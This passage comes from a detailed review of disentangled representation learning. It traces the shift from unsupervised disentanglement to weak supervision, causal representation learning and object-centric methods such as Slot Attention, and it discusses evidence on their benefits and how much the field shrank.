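Nearly all the agents mastered the reaching task, which left little room for improvement in the easier tests. When a sphere in a familiar colour replaced the cube, for example, the average success score was still 95 per cent. The agents also received the joint angles directly, so they needed little from the encoder beyond the cube's position. A task that depends on more factors might show a benefit from disentanglement. The result still undermines the explanation in *DARLA*, which was also based on agents that reached for objects, because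 comparing 240 representations tests the cause much better than comparing high and low β.

### Two kinds of null result

When a study finds no benefit from disentanglement, its representations may not have been well disentangled, in which case better methods might still deliver the benefit. Alternatively, they may have been well disentangled and this did not help, which removes a reason for wanting better methods. To tell these explanations apart, a study needs to compare some almost perfectly disentangled representations with entangled ones that contain equally good information about the factors.

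Locatello and colleagues acknowledged that the sample-efficiency experiment in their 2019 critique lacked well-disentangled models. Träuble and colleagues included fully disentangled VAEs and adjusted for the accuracy of the information in the representations. Their null result therefore suggests that disentanglement itself did not help, at least for reaching and pushing. The very small effect that Dittadi and colleagues found on photographs is also hard to attribute to poor disentanglement, since many of their models were almost perfectly disentangled in simulation. Their positive result for new colours is less certain, because the more disentangled models also made the factors easier to predict in general, and the main comparison did not adjust for this.

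Schott and colleagues' results only partly separate the explanations. β-VAE may have failed in their tests because it disentangled the factors poorly. The supervised networks, however, had learned to output the factors, so their failure on unfamiliar values can't be due to a lack of the right variables during training. It is harder to tell from later summaries which explanation fits Montero and colleagues' original results, but the highly disentangled models that failed in their 2024 work clearly fit the second.

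### Whether the results were disappointing

The results for transfer and new combinations of factors can fairly be called disappointing. These were the most ambitious promises of disentanglement, and it seemed to contribute less when experiments isolated its effect better. Often the encoder could not handle unfamiliar images, and separating the factors in familiar images does little to fix that.

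Disentanglement had real but modest benefits in the tests on puzzles, fairness and colours that were new only to the predictor. The benefits were clearest when the later task was about individual factors or the predictor used one latent at a time. A user with a few labels also had an easier option than measuring disentanglement. Träuble and colleagues found that they could predict which agents would perform well after a change by training a small network to predict the factors and testing it under a similar change. None of these experiments measured whether disentanglement made models easier for people to understand, although interpretability was among the original hopes and later became the main reason for training sparse autoencoders.

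## The move to weak supervision and causal representation learning

Researchers could get round the impossibility theorem by giving the learner more than separate, unlabelled observations. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, wrote that doubts about purely unsupervised learning had prompted a shift towards weak supervision, or partial information about the factors. Before the critique, *Challenges in Disentangling Independent Factors of Variation* (2017) had already used pairs of images for which the learner knows which attribute changed but not by how much. It also warned that, in general, nothing guarantees that a model will separate all the factors. After 2019, researchers tried to prove which kinds of extra information are enough.

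### A hundred labels

Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, began with ordinary labels. They argued that researchers who pick good training runs by looking at the results are already supervising their models, and should do so explicitly. They labelled either 100 or 1,000 images in each of four toy datasets, including dSprites, where 100 images are about 0.01 per cent of the total.

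"Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels" first used labels only to choose among models trained without them. The study trained 23,040 models with four established methods, scored each on the few labelled images, and compared the results with scores from 10,000 test images. With 100 labels, the disentanglement metrics MIG and DCI ranked the models in much the same order as the larger test did. A third metric, SAP, was less reliable because it has to train a classifier for each factor, and the Cars3D dataset has more types of car than there were labels.

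The team then used the labels in training, adding a term to the objective that rewards each latent for predicting its assigned factor. With 100 labels, this gave the best result in 70.5 per cent of comparisons across datasets and metrics. The advantage shrank only a little when the labels were rough (64.8 per cent with at most five values per factor) or when each label had a 10 per cent chance of being random (67.5 per cent). It disappeared when the labels covered only two of the factors.

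On toy datasets, a hundred labels largely solve the problem of choosing a model. But someone has to name the factors before labelling them, so this approach gives up on discovering unknown factors. Locatello and colleagues also acknowledged that it cannot work where people cannot interpret the observations.

### Why pairs of images break the symmetry

Training on pairs of images requires less prior knowledge. In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Locatello, Poole and colleagues trained models on pairs that shared some factors and differed in others, without labeling which factors had changed or how many. Nearby frames from a video of a robot arm are an example, since some joints will have moved and others won't have.

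A learner cannot rule out the rotated code from the theorem using single images. That code stores the difference and the sum of an arrow's size and horizontal position, each divided by √2. Suppose the learner instead sees a pair of images in which an arrow of size 0 moves from position 0 to position 1. The size entry in the separate code stays at 0, but both entries in the rotated code change, from (0, 0) to (−0.71, 0.71). A learner that requires one entry to stay fixed within each pair must therefore reject the rotated code.

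The same reasoning excludes every other smooth, reversible mixture. An entry that stays fixed however the position changes must be a function of size alone. Pairs in which only the size changes show that the other entry is a function of position alone. Training doesn't require labels for which factor changed in each pair, because a smooth, reversible code cannot keep one entry fixed for some of the pairs that share a size and the other entry fixed for the rest.

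With three or more factors, different pairs have to share different factors. If every pair shares both horizontal and vertical position, the learner can separate size from position but may still mix the two coordinates. If other pairs share size and horizontal position, horizontal position is the only factor common to both kinds of pair, and the learner can isolate it. The theorem requires that, for each factor, some two sets of shared factors have only that factor in common. It also assumes continuous factors, a smooth and reversible drawing process, unlimited data, and a known number of changes per pair. Under these conditions, the learner recovers every factor up to the order of the entries and a reversible transformation of each one, such as storing the logarithm of size instead of size.

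The training method has to estimate which latents a pair of images shares. For each latent, the main version, Ada-GVAE, computes the divergence between the encoder's distributions for the two images. It treats a latent as shared if its divergence is below the midpoint between the smallest and largest divergences. With divergences of 0.1, 0.3 and 4.1, the midpoint is 2.1, so the first two latents count as shared. Ada-GVAE replaces the two distributions of each shared latent with their average, then applies the β-VAE objective to both images.

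The team trained 6,000 models on pairs and compared them with 9,000 unsupervised ones. The table shows median DCI scores, and the unsupervised score for each dataset comes from the best of six methods.

| Dataset | β-VAE | Best unsupervised method | Ada-GVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| SmallNORB | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Cars3D | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| Shapes3D | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
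| MPI3D (photographs) | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.40 |

Users can also choose among these models without labels, because those with lower reconstruction error on the pairs tended to be better disentangled. Models selected this way were competitive with unsupervised models selected using full labels. The 2019 critique had left this selection problem unsolved.

Locatello, Poole and colleagues concluded that pairs of images are enough to learn disentangled representations reliably. The table supports this for Shapes3D, but median scores of 0.48 on dSprites and 0.40 on MPI3D are still far from one latent per factor, even if model selection would improve on them. Scores were best when only one factor changed within a pair, and fell towards those of β-VAE as more factors changed. The team also redrew known factors independently to make the pairs. In real video, several factors often change together, and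 there is no training signal for separating two factors that always do.

### An auxiliary variable

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, kept to single observations but gave the VAE the extra observed variable that ICA researchers had already used. This auxiliary variable, $u$, can be a class label or a time index, or even the previous observation in a series. Their method, iVAE (identifiable VAE), replaces the fixed prior of the ordinary VAE with one that depends on $u$:

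$$p(x, z \mid u) = p(x \mid z)\,\prod_i p(z_i \mid u).$$

The latents are independent of one another for any given value of $u$, but their distributions change as $u$ changes. Suppose $u$ indicates which half of a recording an observation comes from. In the first half, two Gaussian latents both have variance 1, and rotating them by 45 degrees gives a code whose entries are also independent. In the second half, the variance of the first latent rises to 4. The rotated entries then have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so they are no longer independent. Among linear codes, only those that keep the two latents separate have independent entries in both halves.

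Nonlinear mixing requires more variety. If there are $n$ latents and $k$ numbers describe how each one's distribution changes, the theorem requires at least $nk + 1$ values of $u$ at which these numbers differ in sufficiently unrelated ways. Five latents whose means and variances both change therefore require 11 values of $u$, such as 11 segments of a recording.

In general, iVAE recovers the latents only up to a transformation of each one and a linear mixture of the results. Under further conditions, the mixture reduces to a reordering, so each recovered latent is a function of one true latent. The main exception is Gaussian latents whose means change while their variances stay fixed, because rotating the latents again makes no difference to the fit. This exception matters in practice, since *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (2022) describes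 iVAE as using this kind of prior, for which the theorem guarantees recovery only up to a linear mixture.

Khemakhem and colleagues tested iVAE on five simulated sources, with 40 segments of 1,000 samples each. The recovered latents had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true sources, while the ordinary VAE, β-VAE and β-TCVAE failed. The simulated data were designed to meet the theorem's assumptions, so the result confirms the theory but doesn't show how often real data meet them. They also used iVAE to infer causal links between brain regions from scans. Two of the inferred links were anatomically impossible as direct connections, but both could be indirect effects. After publication, the team found an error in their proof for discrete observations and withdrew that part of the claim.

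### When the factors are correlated

Labels, pairs and auxiliary variables all get around the theorem, but much of this work still assumed that the factors vary independently, which they don't in most real data. For example, tall people tend to have long feet. Träuble, Creager and colleagues used this example in *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* to introduce a study of 4,260 models trained on versions of dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D in which two factors were correlated.

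When the factors in the data are correlated, the usual VAE objective provably works against disentanglement. Because the prior draws each latent independently, a model with one latent for height and another for foot length would generate many tall people with tiny feet, who hardly occur in the data. A model fits better if one latent represents overall size and the other represents the departure from normal proportions. The 2019 theorem showed that entangled and disentangled models can fit the data equally well, but with correlated factors and an independent prior, only an entangled model can fit the data perfectly.

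When Träuble, Creager and colleagues strongly correlated object size with viewing angle in Shapes3D, that pair's entanglement score was 0.38, compared with a median of 0.09 for the other pairs of factors. Without the correlation, the same pair scored 0.08. Metrics that average over all the factors did not reveal the entanglement. Using a hundred labels for the two factors reduced the score to 0.17, and models trained on pairs of images often reached perfect DCI scores despite the correlation.

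*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) reports that forcing latents to be independent fails when the factors are correlated in the data, even if every factor is labeled. It proposes requiring conditional independence instead.

Causal models offered another. Two factors may be correlated because one affects the other, or because something else, such as age, affects both. Researchers in causality therefore assume that the mechanisms are independent, meaning the separate processes that give each variable its value. In the earlier example of large animals photographed mostly outdoors, an animal's size affects the setting, so

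$$p(\text{size}, \text{setting}) = p(\text{size})\,p(\text{setting} \mid \text{size}).$$

If the photographers move all their work into a studio, the second term changes but the first does not. Changing one mechanism in this way is an intervention, and it can reveal separate mechanisms even when the variables are correlated. Locatello, Poole and colleagues had already described the second image in each of their pairs as the result of intervening on some of the factors.

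### The causal programme

Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues turned this connection into a research programme in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021). They pointed out that most work on causality starts with the variables already given. An epidemiologist has a table with columns for smoking and lung cancer, whereas a robot with a camera has only pixels. They defined causal representation learning as "the discovery of high-level causal variables from low-level observations". They also argued that causality could help with transfer and generalisation, the two areas where tests of disentanglement had been most disappointing.

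Much of the later theory concerns which interventions are enough to identify the hidden variables. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) describes a result that Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues published in 2023. The result applies when each hidden variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus Gaussian noise, and a nonlinear function turns the hidden variables into observations. Given a separate dataset for an intervention on each variable, a learner can recover the variables and the graph of causal relations among them, up to harmless changes such as reordering and rescaling.

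This works for roughly the same reason that pairs do. Only one mechanism changes in each dataset, and a code that mixed the variables would make several mechanisms appear to change. But the data no longer has to show the same scene before and after the change, so it is easier to collect.

The result still requires researchers to intervene on each hidden variable separately, before they have identified the variables. Biologists can come close to this by switching off one gene at a time, but it is hard to see how anyone could do it for an existing collection of photographs.

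### Who moved, and where

Of the seven researchers who wrote the 2021 programme, three (Schölkopf, Locatello and Stefan Bauer) had also worked on the 2019 critique. A fourth, Bengio, had argued for disentangling in 2012, and in 2023 he co-wrote a paper on learning causal representations from interventions. Kingma, who had introduced the VAE with Welling, worked on iVAE. Abhishek Kumar, who had developed DIP-VAE at IBM, worked with Shu and colleagues on weak supervision.

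Locatello's research followed the change of agenda closely. The second half of his thesis starts with the critique of unsupervised disentanglement, moves on to learning from a few labels and from pairs of observations, and ends with learning about several objects at once. He did this work in Schölkopf's department in Tübingen, Gunnar Rätsch's group at ETH Zurich and Google Brain, and later also published on causal representations.

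Some of these people had been working on related problems all along. Schölkopf had published on causal learning by 2012 and co-wrote a textbook on causal inference in 2017. Aapo Hyvärinen, a co-author of iVAE, had worked on nonlinear ICA since the 1990s. Causal representation learning brought them together with former disentanglement researchers.

The field also gained a specialist conference, Causal Learning and Reasoning (CLeaR). At its third meeting, in 2024, Bing, Runge and two colleagues presented a result on interventions that affect several variables at once. The large machine-learning conferences still published much of the work, including Buchholz and colleagues' theorem (NeurIPS 2023) and Gamella and colleagues' test (ICML 2025).

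### A test with real light

The new theorems avoid the impossibility result by adding assumptions, so their practical value depends on how the methods perform when those assumptions hold only approximately. Gamella and colleagues found that researchers mostly evaluated new methods on synthetic data generated according to each method's assumptions. Gamella's team instead tested three methods on a simple physical system.

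The system is a tunnel with a coloured lamp at one end, a camera at the other, and two rotating polarising filters in between. The true factors are the five settings the experimenters control: the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters. The filters dim the light by an amount that depends on the angle between them. An ordinary network trained on labels could recover all five settings from the images, so the images contain enough information to identify them. The team also built a noise-free simulator of the tunnel to help explain any failures.

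The first method, from Buchholz and colleagues, received 60,000 images with an intervention on each setting. Its latents had an average correlation with the true factors of 0.89 on simulated images but only 0.29 on real ones. Its estimated causal graph averaged 2 errors on simulated images and 7.6 on real ones, and five training runs on the real images produced very different graphs. Gamella and colleagues attributed the failure to noise, since the method assumes that the same settings always produce exactly the same image.

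The second method compares different kinds of measurement and should recover the factors they share. It found the three colours by comparing images with light-sensor readings. But when the second measurement was an almost perfect reading of a filter's angle, the method failed to extract that angle from the images. The third method, CITRIS, learns from sequences in which each step is labelled with the factor the experimenters changed. Its score for matching latents to factors, which should be close to 1, was 0.09 on real images and 0.12 on simulated ones.

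CITRIS's developers had selected their models using a measure that requires the true factors. Gamella and colleagues skipped this step because a real user would not know those factors. Skipping it may have lowered CITRIS's scores. The 2019 critique had exposed the same problem with model selection.

The test is also limited to one method from each of three families, and the selection favours methods with usable code. The experimenters chose the causal relations among the settings themselves, so the test is mainly about how factors turn into measurements. For the second and third methods, they could not rule out that an unsuitable network or too little data caused the failure. After discussions with Locatello and others, they clarified one point about the tunnel and corrected a statement about a metric, but they still concluded that all three methods fail to recover the factors consistently.

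Causal representation learning avoids the impossibility theorem but still has the practical problems reported alongside it. Its methods can depend heavily on training details, and good results on synthetic data are weak evidence of performance elsewhere.

### Whether theory should come first

A defender of the field could reply that theory should come before application. From 2016 to 2018, researchers built one method after another without knowing whether the problem had a solution. With an identifiability theorem, experimenters can work out what data to collect and which assumption to suspect when a method fails. For example, Buchholz and colleagues' method assumes no noise, and it worked on the noise-free images but failed on the noisy ones.

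The reply is less convincing for the other two methods, which had similar trouble with the noise-free images. An identifiability theorem describes the best solution given unlimited data, but a training algorithm may never find it. Gamella and colleagues argue that the field has mostly responded to its lack of applications by proving theorems with weaker assumptions, although theory is no longer the only bottleneck. They want as much effort to go into reliable, reproducible software. Theorists might need tests like theirs too, because the second method they tested succeeded with light-sensor readings that violated one of its assumptions and failed with angle readings that satisfied it.

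## The move to object-centric learning

Most of the methods described so far, including the causal ones, give every image the same list of latents. This suits dSprites, where each image contains one shape, but street photographs contain varying numbers of objects. Object-centric learning gives each object its own small representation.

### Whose colour is it?

Suppose a network has four perfectly disentangled latents, which respond to red, green, apples and pears. A picture of a red apple and a green pear activates all four. So does a picture of a green apple and a red pear, so nobody can tell from the latents alone which picture the network received. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, use this example to explain the binding problem, the problem of keeping track of which properties belong together. They credit Frank Rosenblatt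 with pointing out a simple form of it in 1961.

Latents that hold quantities have the same problem, since one size latent can't store the sizes of two arrows. A network could use a separate set of latents for each arrow, but then it needs a rule for which arrow comes first. If the rule is left to right and one arrow slides past the other, the two size latents suddenly swap values, although neither arrow has changed size. Unless both sets use the same format, a classifier that has learned to recognise large arrows from the first set would also have to learn to recognise them from the second.

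Greff and colleagues surveyed several solutions. The simplest gives each object a slot, which is a list of numbers describing that object in a format shared by all slots. They still wanted the numbers within each slot to be disentangled. Van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber had also worked on the study of reasoning puzzles that found one of the clearer benefits of disentanglement, so the survey's argument extended the earlier programme rather than rejecting it.

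Greff, Kaufman and colleagues (2019) had earlier shown the problem in a trained model. In *Multi-Object Representation Learning with Iterative Variational Inference*, they trained a VAE on scenes with one object, and its latents separated the factors well. When they trained the same VAE on scenes with several objects, changing one latent altered several properties of several objects at once. Their evidence is a set of latent traversals, which illustrate the problem but don't measure how often it occurs.

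### MONet and IODINE

In January 2019, the β-VAE group at DeepMind presented *MONet* (Burgess, Matthey and colleagues, 2019), a method for scenes with several objects. Five of the paper's seven authors (Burgess, Matthey, Higgins, Botvinick and Lerchner) had also worked on β-VAE. The critique by Locatello and colleagues had been public for only two months, so it is unlikely to have caused the group's move to such scenes. The paper's stated reason is that existing methods were "limited to simple scenes with only one predominant object".

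MONet uses one network to divide up the image and a VAE to describe the pieces. The first network produces a series of masks, each of which assigns every pixel a number between 0 and 1. If the first mask assigns a pixel 0.9, later masks can share only the remaining 0.1, and the last mask gets whatever is left. The VAE then encodes and reconstructs each masked region, using the same weights every time. The training objective keeps β-VAE's weighted penalty to encourage disentangled latents for each region.

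Although this objective has no term for objects, Burgess, Matthey and colleagues expected the masks to follow them, because a network of limited size should redraw one object at a time more accurately than a whole scene. They tested this by supplying masks instead of having the network learn them. The reconstruction error was much lower with correct masks than with one mask over the entire image, and it was highest with masks from a different scene. Masks that fit the objects therefore help reduce the loss, so training favors learning them.

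Greff, Kaufman and colleagues, including several of the MONet researchers, followed with IODINE in March 2019 and presented it at the same conference as the critique. As *Benchmarking Unsupervised Object Representations for Video Sequences* (2020) explains, IODINE generates images in the same way as MONet, but it starts with a guess about the whole image and refines it over several steps instead of cutting out one region after another. In one test, the IODINE team removed all green spheres from the training images, and the trained model could still represent a green sphere. Many disentangled models had failed on new combinations of this kind, although the evidence for IODINE's success here is an example rather than a score.

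### Slot Attention, step by step

Locatello, who had led the critique, moved to this problem during an internship at Google Brain in Amsterdam. His thesis abstract ends by discussing the "conceptual limits" of disentangled representations and proposing a different approach based on grouping. That approach is Slot Attention, which Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues designed to fill the slots more simply and quickly (*Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, 2020).

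A convolutional network first turns the image into a list of vectors $x_i$, one for each location. The method then draws a starting value for each slot at random, from a single Gaussian whose mean and spread it has learned. For every location $i$ and slot $j$, it computes a score $M_{ij}$ that measures how well they match. It converts the scores into shares $a_{ij}$ and uses these to compute a weighted mean $u_j$ for each slot:

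$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{M_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{M_{il}}}, \qquad u_j = \frac{\sum_i a_{ij}\, v(x_i)}{\sum_i a_{ij}}.$$

Here $v$ is a learned linear map. The sum in the first formula runs over slots, so the shares of each location add up to one. Slots compete in the sense that one can gain a larger share only if the others lose some. A small recurrent network then combines each slot's old value with $u_j$ to give its new value. The procedure runs three times for each input during training.

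Suppose a location on the apple scores 2 with slot A and 0 with slot B. Slot A's share of that location is $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or 0.88, and slot B's is 0.12. If a location on the pear has the opposite scores, slot A receives information mostly about the apple and slot B mostly about the pear. Each slot then becomes more like its own fruit, which tends to push the scores further apart. If the apple's scores become 4 and 0, slot A's share rises to 0.98.

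Standard attention would make each slot's shares add up to one across locations, so both slots could draw mainly on the apple and leave the pear unrepresented. The slots start with random values because two slots with identical values would receive identical updates in every round. Since all slots come from the same distribution, a user can add more of them for a scene with more objects.

When the model is trained without labels, a decoder turns each slot separately into a picture and a mask, then combines the pictures according to the masks. The only training signal is the squared error between the combined picture and the original image.

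These choices supply a strong inductive bias by assuming that an image consists of parts, that each location belongs mostly to one part, that the same format can describe every part, and that the order of the parts is meaningless. Under the 2019 theorem, a code could mix any factors as long as the decoder could undo the mixing. A decoder that draws each slot separately cannot recover two objects' sizes if one slot holds their sum and another their difference, so this design rules out such mixtures between objects. Within a slot, however, the apple's size and colour can be as entangled as before. MONet and IODINE kept the VAE penalty to discourage this, but Slot Attention dropped it.

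### Scores on synthetic scenes

Researchers tested all three methods on CLEVR6 and Multi-dSprites. CLEVR6 contains rendered images of up to six simple solid objects. The MONet team made Multi-dSprites by colouring one to four dSprites shapes and placing them on one background. The usual score was the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which measures how closely the predicted and true masks agree on which pixels belong together, with 0 for chance and 100 per cent for a perfect match. The table shows the averages that Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues reported over five random seeds. It also covers Tetrominoes, a dataset of images that each contain three Tetris-like pieces. The last row gives the results for an ordinary network that outputs the slots in a fixed order.

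| Method | CLEVR6 | Multi-dSprites | Tetrominoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention | 98.8 | 91.3 | 99.5 |
| IODINE | 98.8 | 76.7 | 99.2 |
| MONet | 96.2 | 90.4 | – |
| Ordered slots | 60.4 | 60.3 | 25.1 |

Random seeds mattered much less than they had for disentanglement. Slot Attention's scores had a standard deviation of at most 0.3 points, although the team excluded one of the five Tetrominoes runs, in which the model had cut the images into stripes. That run had a much higher reconstruction error on the training images, so a user could have identified and discarded it without labels. The 2019 critique had found no comparable way to identify bad VAE runs.

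As in the dSprites period, the data were synthetic and the scores needed labels. Greff, Kaufman and colleagues even chose the best settings for each model by its average ARI, which a user without true masks could not do. The scores also left out background pixels, so they did not reflect Slot Attention's usual spreading of a plain background across all its slots. Colour was also an unusually good guide to objects in these datasets. On a version of Multi-dSprites with white shapes on black, Slot Attention scored only 69.4 per cent, though it did nearly as well on greyscale CLEVR6 as on the original.

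### From pixels to features

Colour was a much worse guide to objects in photographs. When Greff, Kaufman and colleagues trained IODINE on ImageNet, it mostly grouped regions of similar colour rather than objects. Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues expected Slot Attention to do poorly on complicated textures and backgrounds too, because it used the same decoder and reconstruction loss as IODINE.

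*Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* (2022), by Maximilian Seitzer and others, argues that training a model to reconstruct pixels does little to make it find objects, because the model can reduce its error quickly by getting the colours roughly right. The paper's method, DINOSAUR, keeps Slot Attention but reconstructs the features of DINO, a network trained on ImageNet without labels. These features vary little within an object, so a slot needs less information to describe an object's features than its pixels. Seitzer's β-VAE in the 2019 disentanglement competition had also reconstructed features, though from a network trained on human labels.

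The team's experiments support this explanation. When they gave Slot Attention a pretrained DINO encoder but trained it to reconstruct pixels, it produced striped masks. When they trained an encoder from scratch to help reconstruct DINO features, it did about as well as a pretrained one. The improvement therefore came mainly from reconstructing DINO features rather than from using a pretrained encoder.

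They also compared the methods with two simple baselines. One divides every image into regular blocks, and the other applies a standard clustering algorithm to the DINO features. On MOVi, a synthetic dataset with realistic scanned objects, Slot Attention did about as well as the blocks and worse than the clustering. DINOSAUR beat both baselines, and they described it as the first fully unsupervised object-centric method to work on unrestricted photographs.

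Some of DINOSAUR's results were weak. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs that often show dozens of objects, its mean best overlap was 28 or 32 per cent, depending on the decoder. To calculate this score, the team took the predicted mask that best fit each object, divided the area it shared with the true mask by the total area the two covered, and averaged the results. The decoder with the higher score often put several objects of the same kind into one slot, and the number of slots affected whether the model split an object into parts. Whether to treat a car or its wheels as the unit depends on what the user needs, like the choice between hue and screen colours, and cannot be determined from photographs alone.

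COCO let researchers test object-centric methods on real scenes, because people can outline the objects in a photograph. Disentanglement researchers had no comparable list of factors for such scenes.

### The challenge from segmentation models

In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025), Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues argued that the field had spent too much effort on separating objects. They took two general segmentation models, HQES and SAM, which outline objects of any kind, and tested them without further training on MOVi scenes with 11 to 23 objects. The mean best overlap was 63.8 per cent for HQES and 69.7 per cent for SAM, against 29.9 per cent for the best slot method, an improved version of DINOSAUR. A user can then cut out each outlined object and encode it with any pretrained image network.

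The comparison is uneven, since the segmentation models learned from images with object masks and the slot methods did not. The MONet team conceded in 2019 that supervised models could segment natural images with about a hundred objects. Rubinstein and colleagues argue that there is little reason to insist on unsupervised learning when such models are available. This is persuasive for someone who needs objects from photographs, but less so for someone who wants to know how a learner could discover objects without masks, or who has data for which no general segmentation model exists.

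They also complained that researchers measured how well slots matched objects but seldom tested for the benefits slots were supposed to bring. They found a consistent lack of evidence that slots improved sample efficiency or helped in finding causal mechanisms. The same complaint applied to disentanglement research in 2019.

Rubinstein and colleagues tried to supply such a test with photographs in which the background misleads a classifier. Their method hides everything except one object and then classifies what remains. On Waterbirds, a set of bird images, this raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 83.6 to 96.0 per cent with HQES masks, and to 92.1 per cent with masks from the improved DINOSAUR. But the method used the correct label to choose which object to keep. Without the label, accuracy fell to 86.8 per cent with HQES masks and 83.8 per cent with DINOSAUR masks, so most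 of the benefit on Waterbirds depended on information that a real user would lack. The team was open about this and used the label to separate the quality of the masks from the difficulty of choosing one.

Work on slots has continued. *Semantic Slots for Video Object-Centric Learning* (2026) uses position-independent slots to simplify object tracking in video. *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery* (2026), which cites Rubinstein and colleagues, addresses evaluation.

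*Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) directly tests one of the promised benefits by comparing slots with dense representations, which keep many more vectors per image. Slots did better on harder tests of new combinations, especially when a small network had to solve the task from the representation. On easier tests, dense representations did as well or better. Seven slots also did considerably better than seven clusters of features, so compression alone does not explain the advantage. But with a larger network, the gain from DINOSAUR-style slots on the hard tests was at most 0.4 per cent. Dittadi and colleagues had found a similar pattern for disentanglement, which helped simple predictors more than neural networks.

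## How much the field shrank, and why

The decline of disentanglement research could mean that researchers wrote fewer papers about it, that those papers became a smaller share of machine learning research, that researchers proposed fewer new ways to find factors without labels, or that the leading groups left. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, if a conference doubles in size while a topic gains a few papers a year, the topic grows but its share falls.

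The leading groups did leave, though gradually. By 2021 several researchers who wrote the 2019 critique were working on causal representation learning or on models that represent each object in a separate slot, and much of the β-VAE team had turned to scenes with several objects. The other three kinds of decline are harder to establish because doing so requires counts.

### Counting papers

In December 2019, a year after the critique came out as a preprint, Prabhu found a dozen papers at NeurIPS with "disentanglement" in the title. He sorted them into papers that analysed or criticised an existing framework and papers that applied one to a problem, though he warned that this was simplistic. He had no group for papers that proposed new objectives. Prabhu credits Olivier Bachem, a co-author of the critique, with three papers on the topic at that conference, so some of the activity came from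 the critics.

There seems to be no later NeurIPS count that uses the same rule. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) has similar standing and is easier to study because it also makes rejected papers public. The table gives the number of ICLR titles containing "disentangl", including those with "disentangled" and "disentangling".

| ICLR papers | Titles with "disentangl" | Titles covered | Share |
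|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted for 2020 (first half of the list) | 6 | 352 | 1.7% |
| Accepted for 2021 (first 40 per cent of the list) | 7 | 346 | 2.0% |
| Submitted for 2021 | 44 | 3,014 | 1.5% |

The first two rows come from ICLR's own lists of titles for 2020 and 2021. The conference accepted 687 papers in 2020 and 860 in 2021, according to Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2020 Venue Overview* and *ICLR 2021 Venue Overview*. The lists have no obvious order, so their opening parts are not proper samples, and a difference of one title is not meaningful.

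The last row is based on *“Disentangling” in ICLR2021*, a Chinese blog post from October 2020. The blogger searched the submissions for "disentangling" and got 92 results, many of them on other subjects. Only 44 of the listed titles contain a form of the word, and a few of those use it in its everyday sense, including one about batch normalisation and adversarial attacks.

These figures show no sign of a collapse in the first two years. Locatello's group was still submitting papers on disentanglement. The submissions were anonymous, but the blogger claimed to recognise two of the group's papers, one by the style of its charts. Some submissions still offered improvements to β-VAE, such as DynamicVAE, which adjusts β automatically during training. But judging by their titles, the seven accepted papers from 2021 are mostly about applications, such as voice conversion and learning from demonstrations,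 or about testing disentanglement, and no title mentions a new general-purpose objective.

The best source for later years is the dataset from *Learning representations of learning representations* (González-Márquez and Kobak, 2024), which contains 24,445 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2024, about half of them sorted into 45 topics. Disentanglement is not one of the 45, though autoencoders (330 papers) and causality (202) are. Its absence is weak evidence that the topic was small. González-Márquez and Kobak built the topics from the 200 most common keywords, leaving out very general keywords and topics with fewer than 50 papers. They assigned each paper to only one topic, so a paper on disentangling with VAEs could appear under autoencoders.

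González-Márquez and Kobak's dataset has since grown to 55,906 submissions, up to 2026. Anyone could search each year's titles and abstracts for "disentangl", divide by the number of submissions, and read a sample to remove everyday uses of the word. Neither the paper nor the dataset's page includes such a count. Until someone publishes one, nobody can say with confidence whether the number of papers on disentanglement rose or fell after 2021.

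A fall in share is more likely, because the conference grew so fast. Paper Copilot's *Venue Summary* lists 1,579 submissions to ICLR in 2019, and ICLR (2026) reports 19,525 valid ones in its latest round. If researchers had kept submitting 44 papers a year with the word in the title, the share of such papers would have dropped from 1.5 per cent in 2021 to about 0.2 per cent in 2026. To keep the share steady, they would have had to submit about 285 in 2026.

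Keyword counts could also mislead, because researchers may stop listing a term while still working on the topic. *Trends and fads in machine learning*, an analysis by the company deepsense.ai, found that "deep learning" fell from 19 per cent of ICLR keywords in 2018 to 11 per cent in 2020. It suggests that researchers had come to think the term too obvious to mention.

### Work that continued

Wang, Chen and colleagues wrote in *Disentangled Representation Learning* (2022) that the topic was attracting increasing attention, but they gave no figures. Theirs was one of at least three long reviews published between early 2022 and April 2023. The other two, both in Chinese, were *A review of disentangled representation learning* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) and *A review of disentangled representation learning for visual data processing and analysis* (2023). Reviews mostly cover earlier work,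 and the journal received the one on visual data in January 2022, so they are better evidence of interest up to 2021 than of growth afterwards.

The word "disentanglement" also spread to applied work. Wang and colleagues list uses in computer vision, language processing, recommendation and graph analysis. *Independence Constrained Disentangled Representation Learning from Epistemological Perspective* (2024) cites disentangling methods for social recommendation and for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step.

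Much of this applied work has a smaller goal. It often separates only two or three groups of factors that matter for a task, according to IEEE's undated reference page *Disentangled representation learning*. Voice conversion, for example, separates the speaker's identity from the words, so that a program can change the voice and keep what was said. The developers know in advance which two things to separate, and their recordings may come labelled by speaker. The impossibility theorem does not apply when such labels are available. These successes are useful, but they provide little evidence about whether a method can discover factors that nobody has named.

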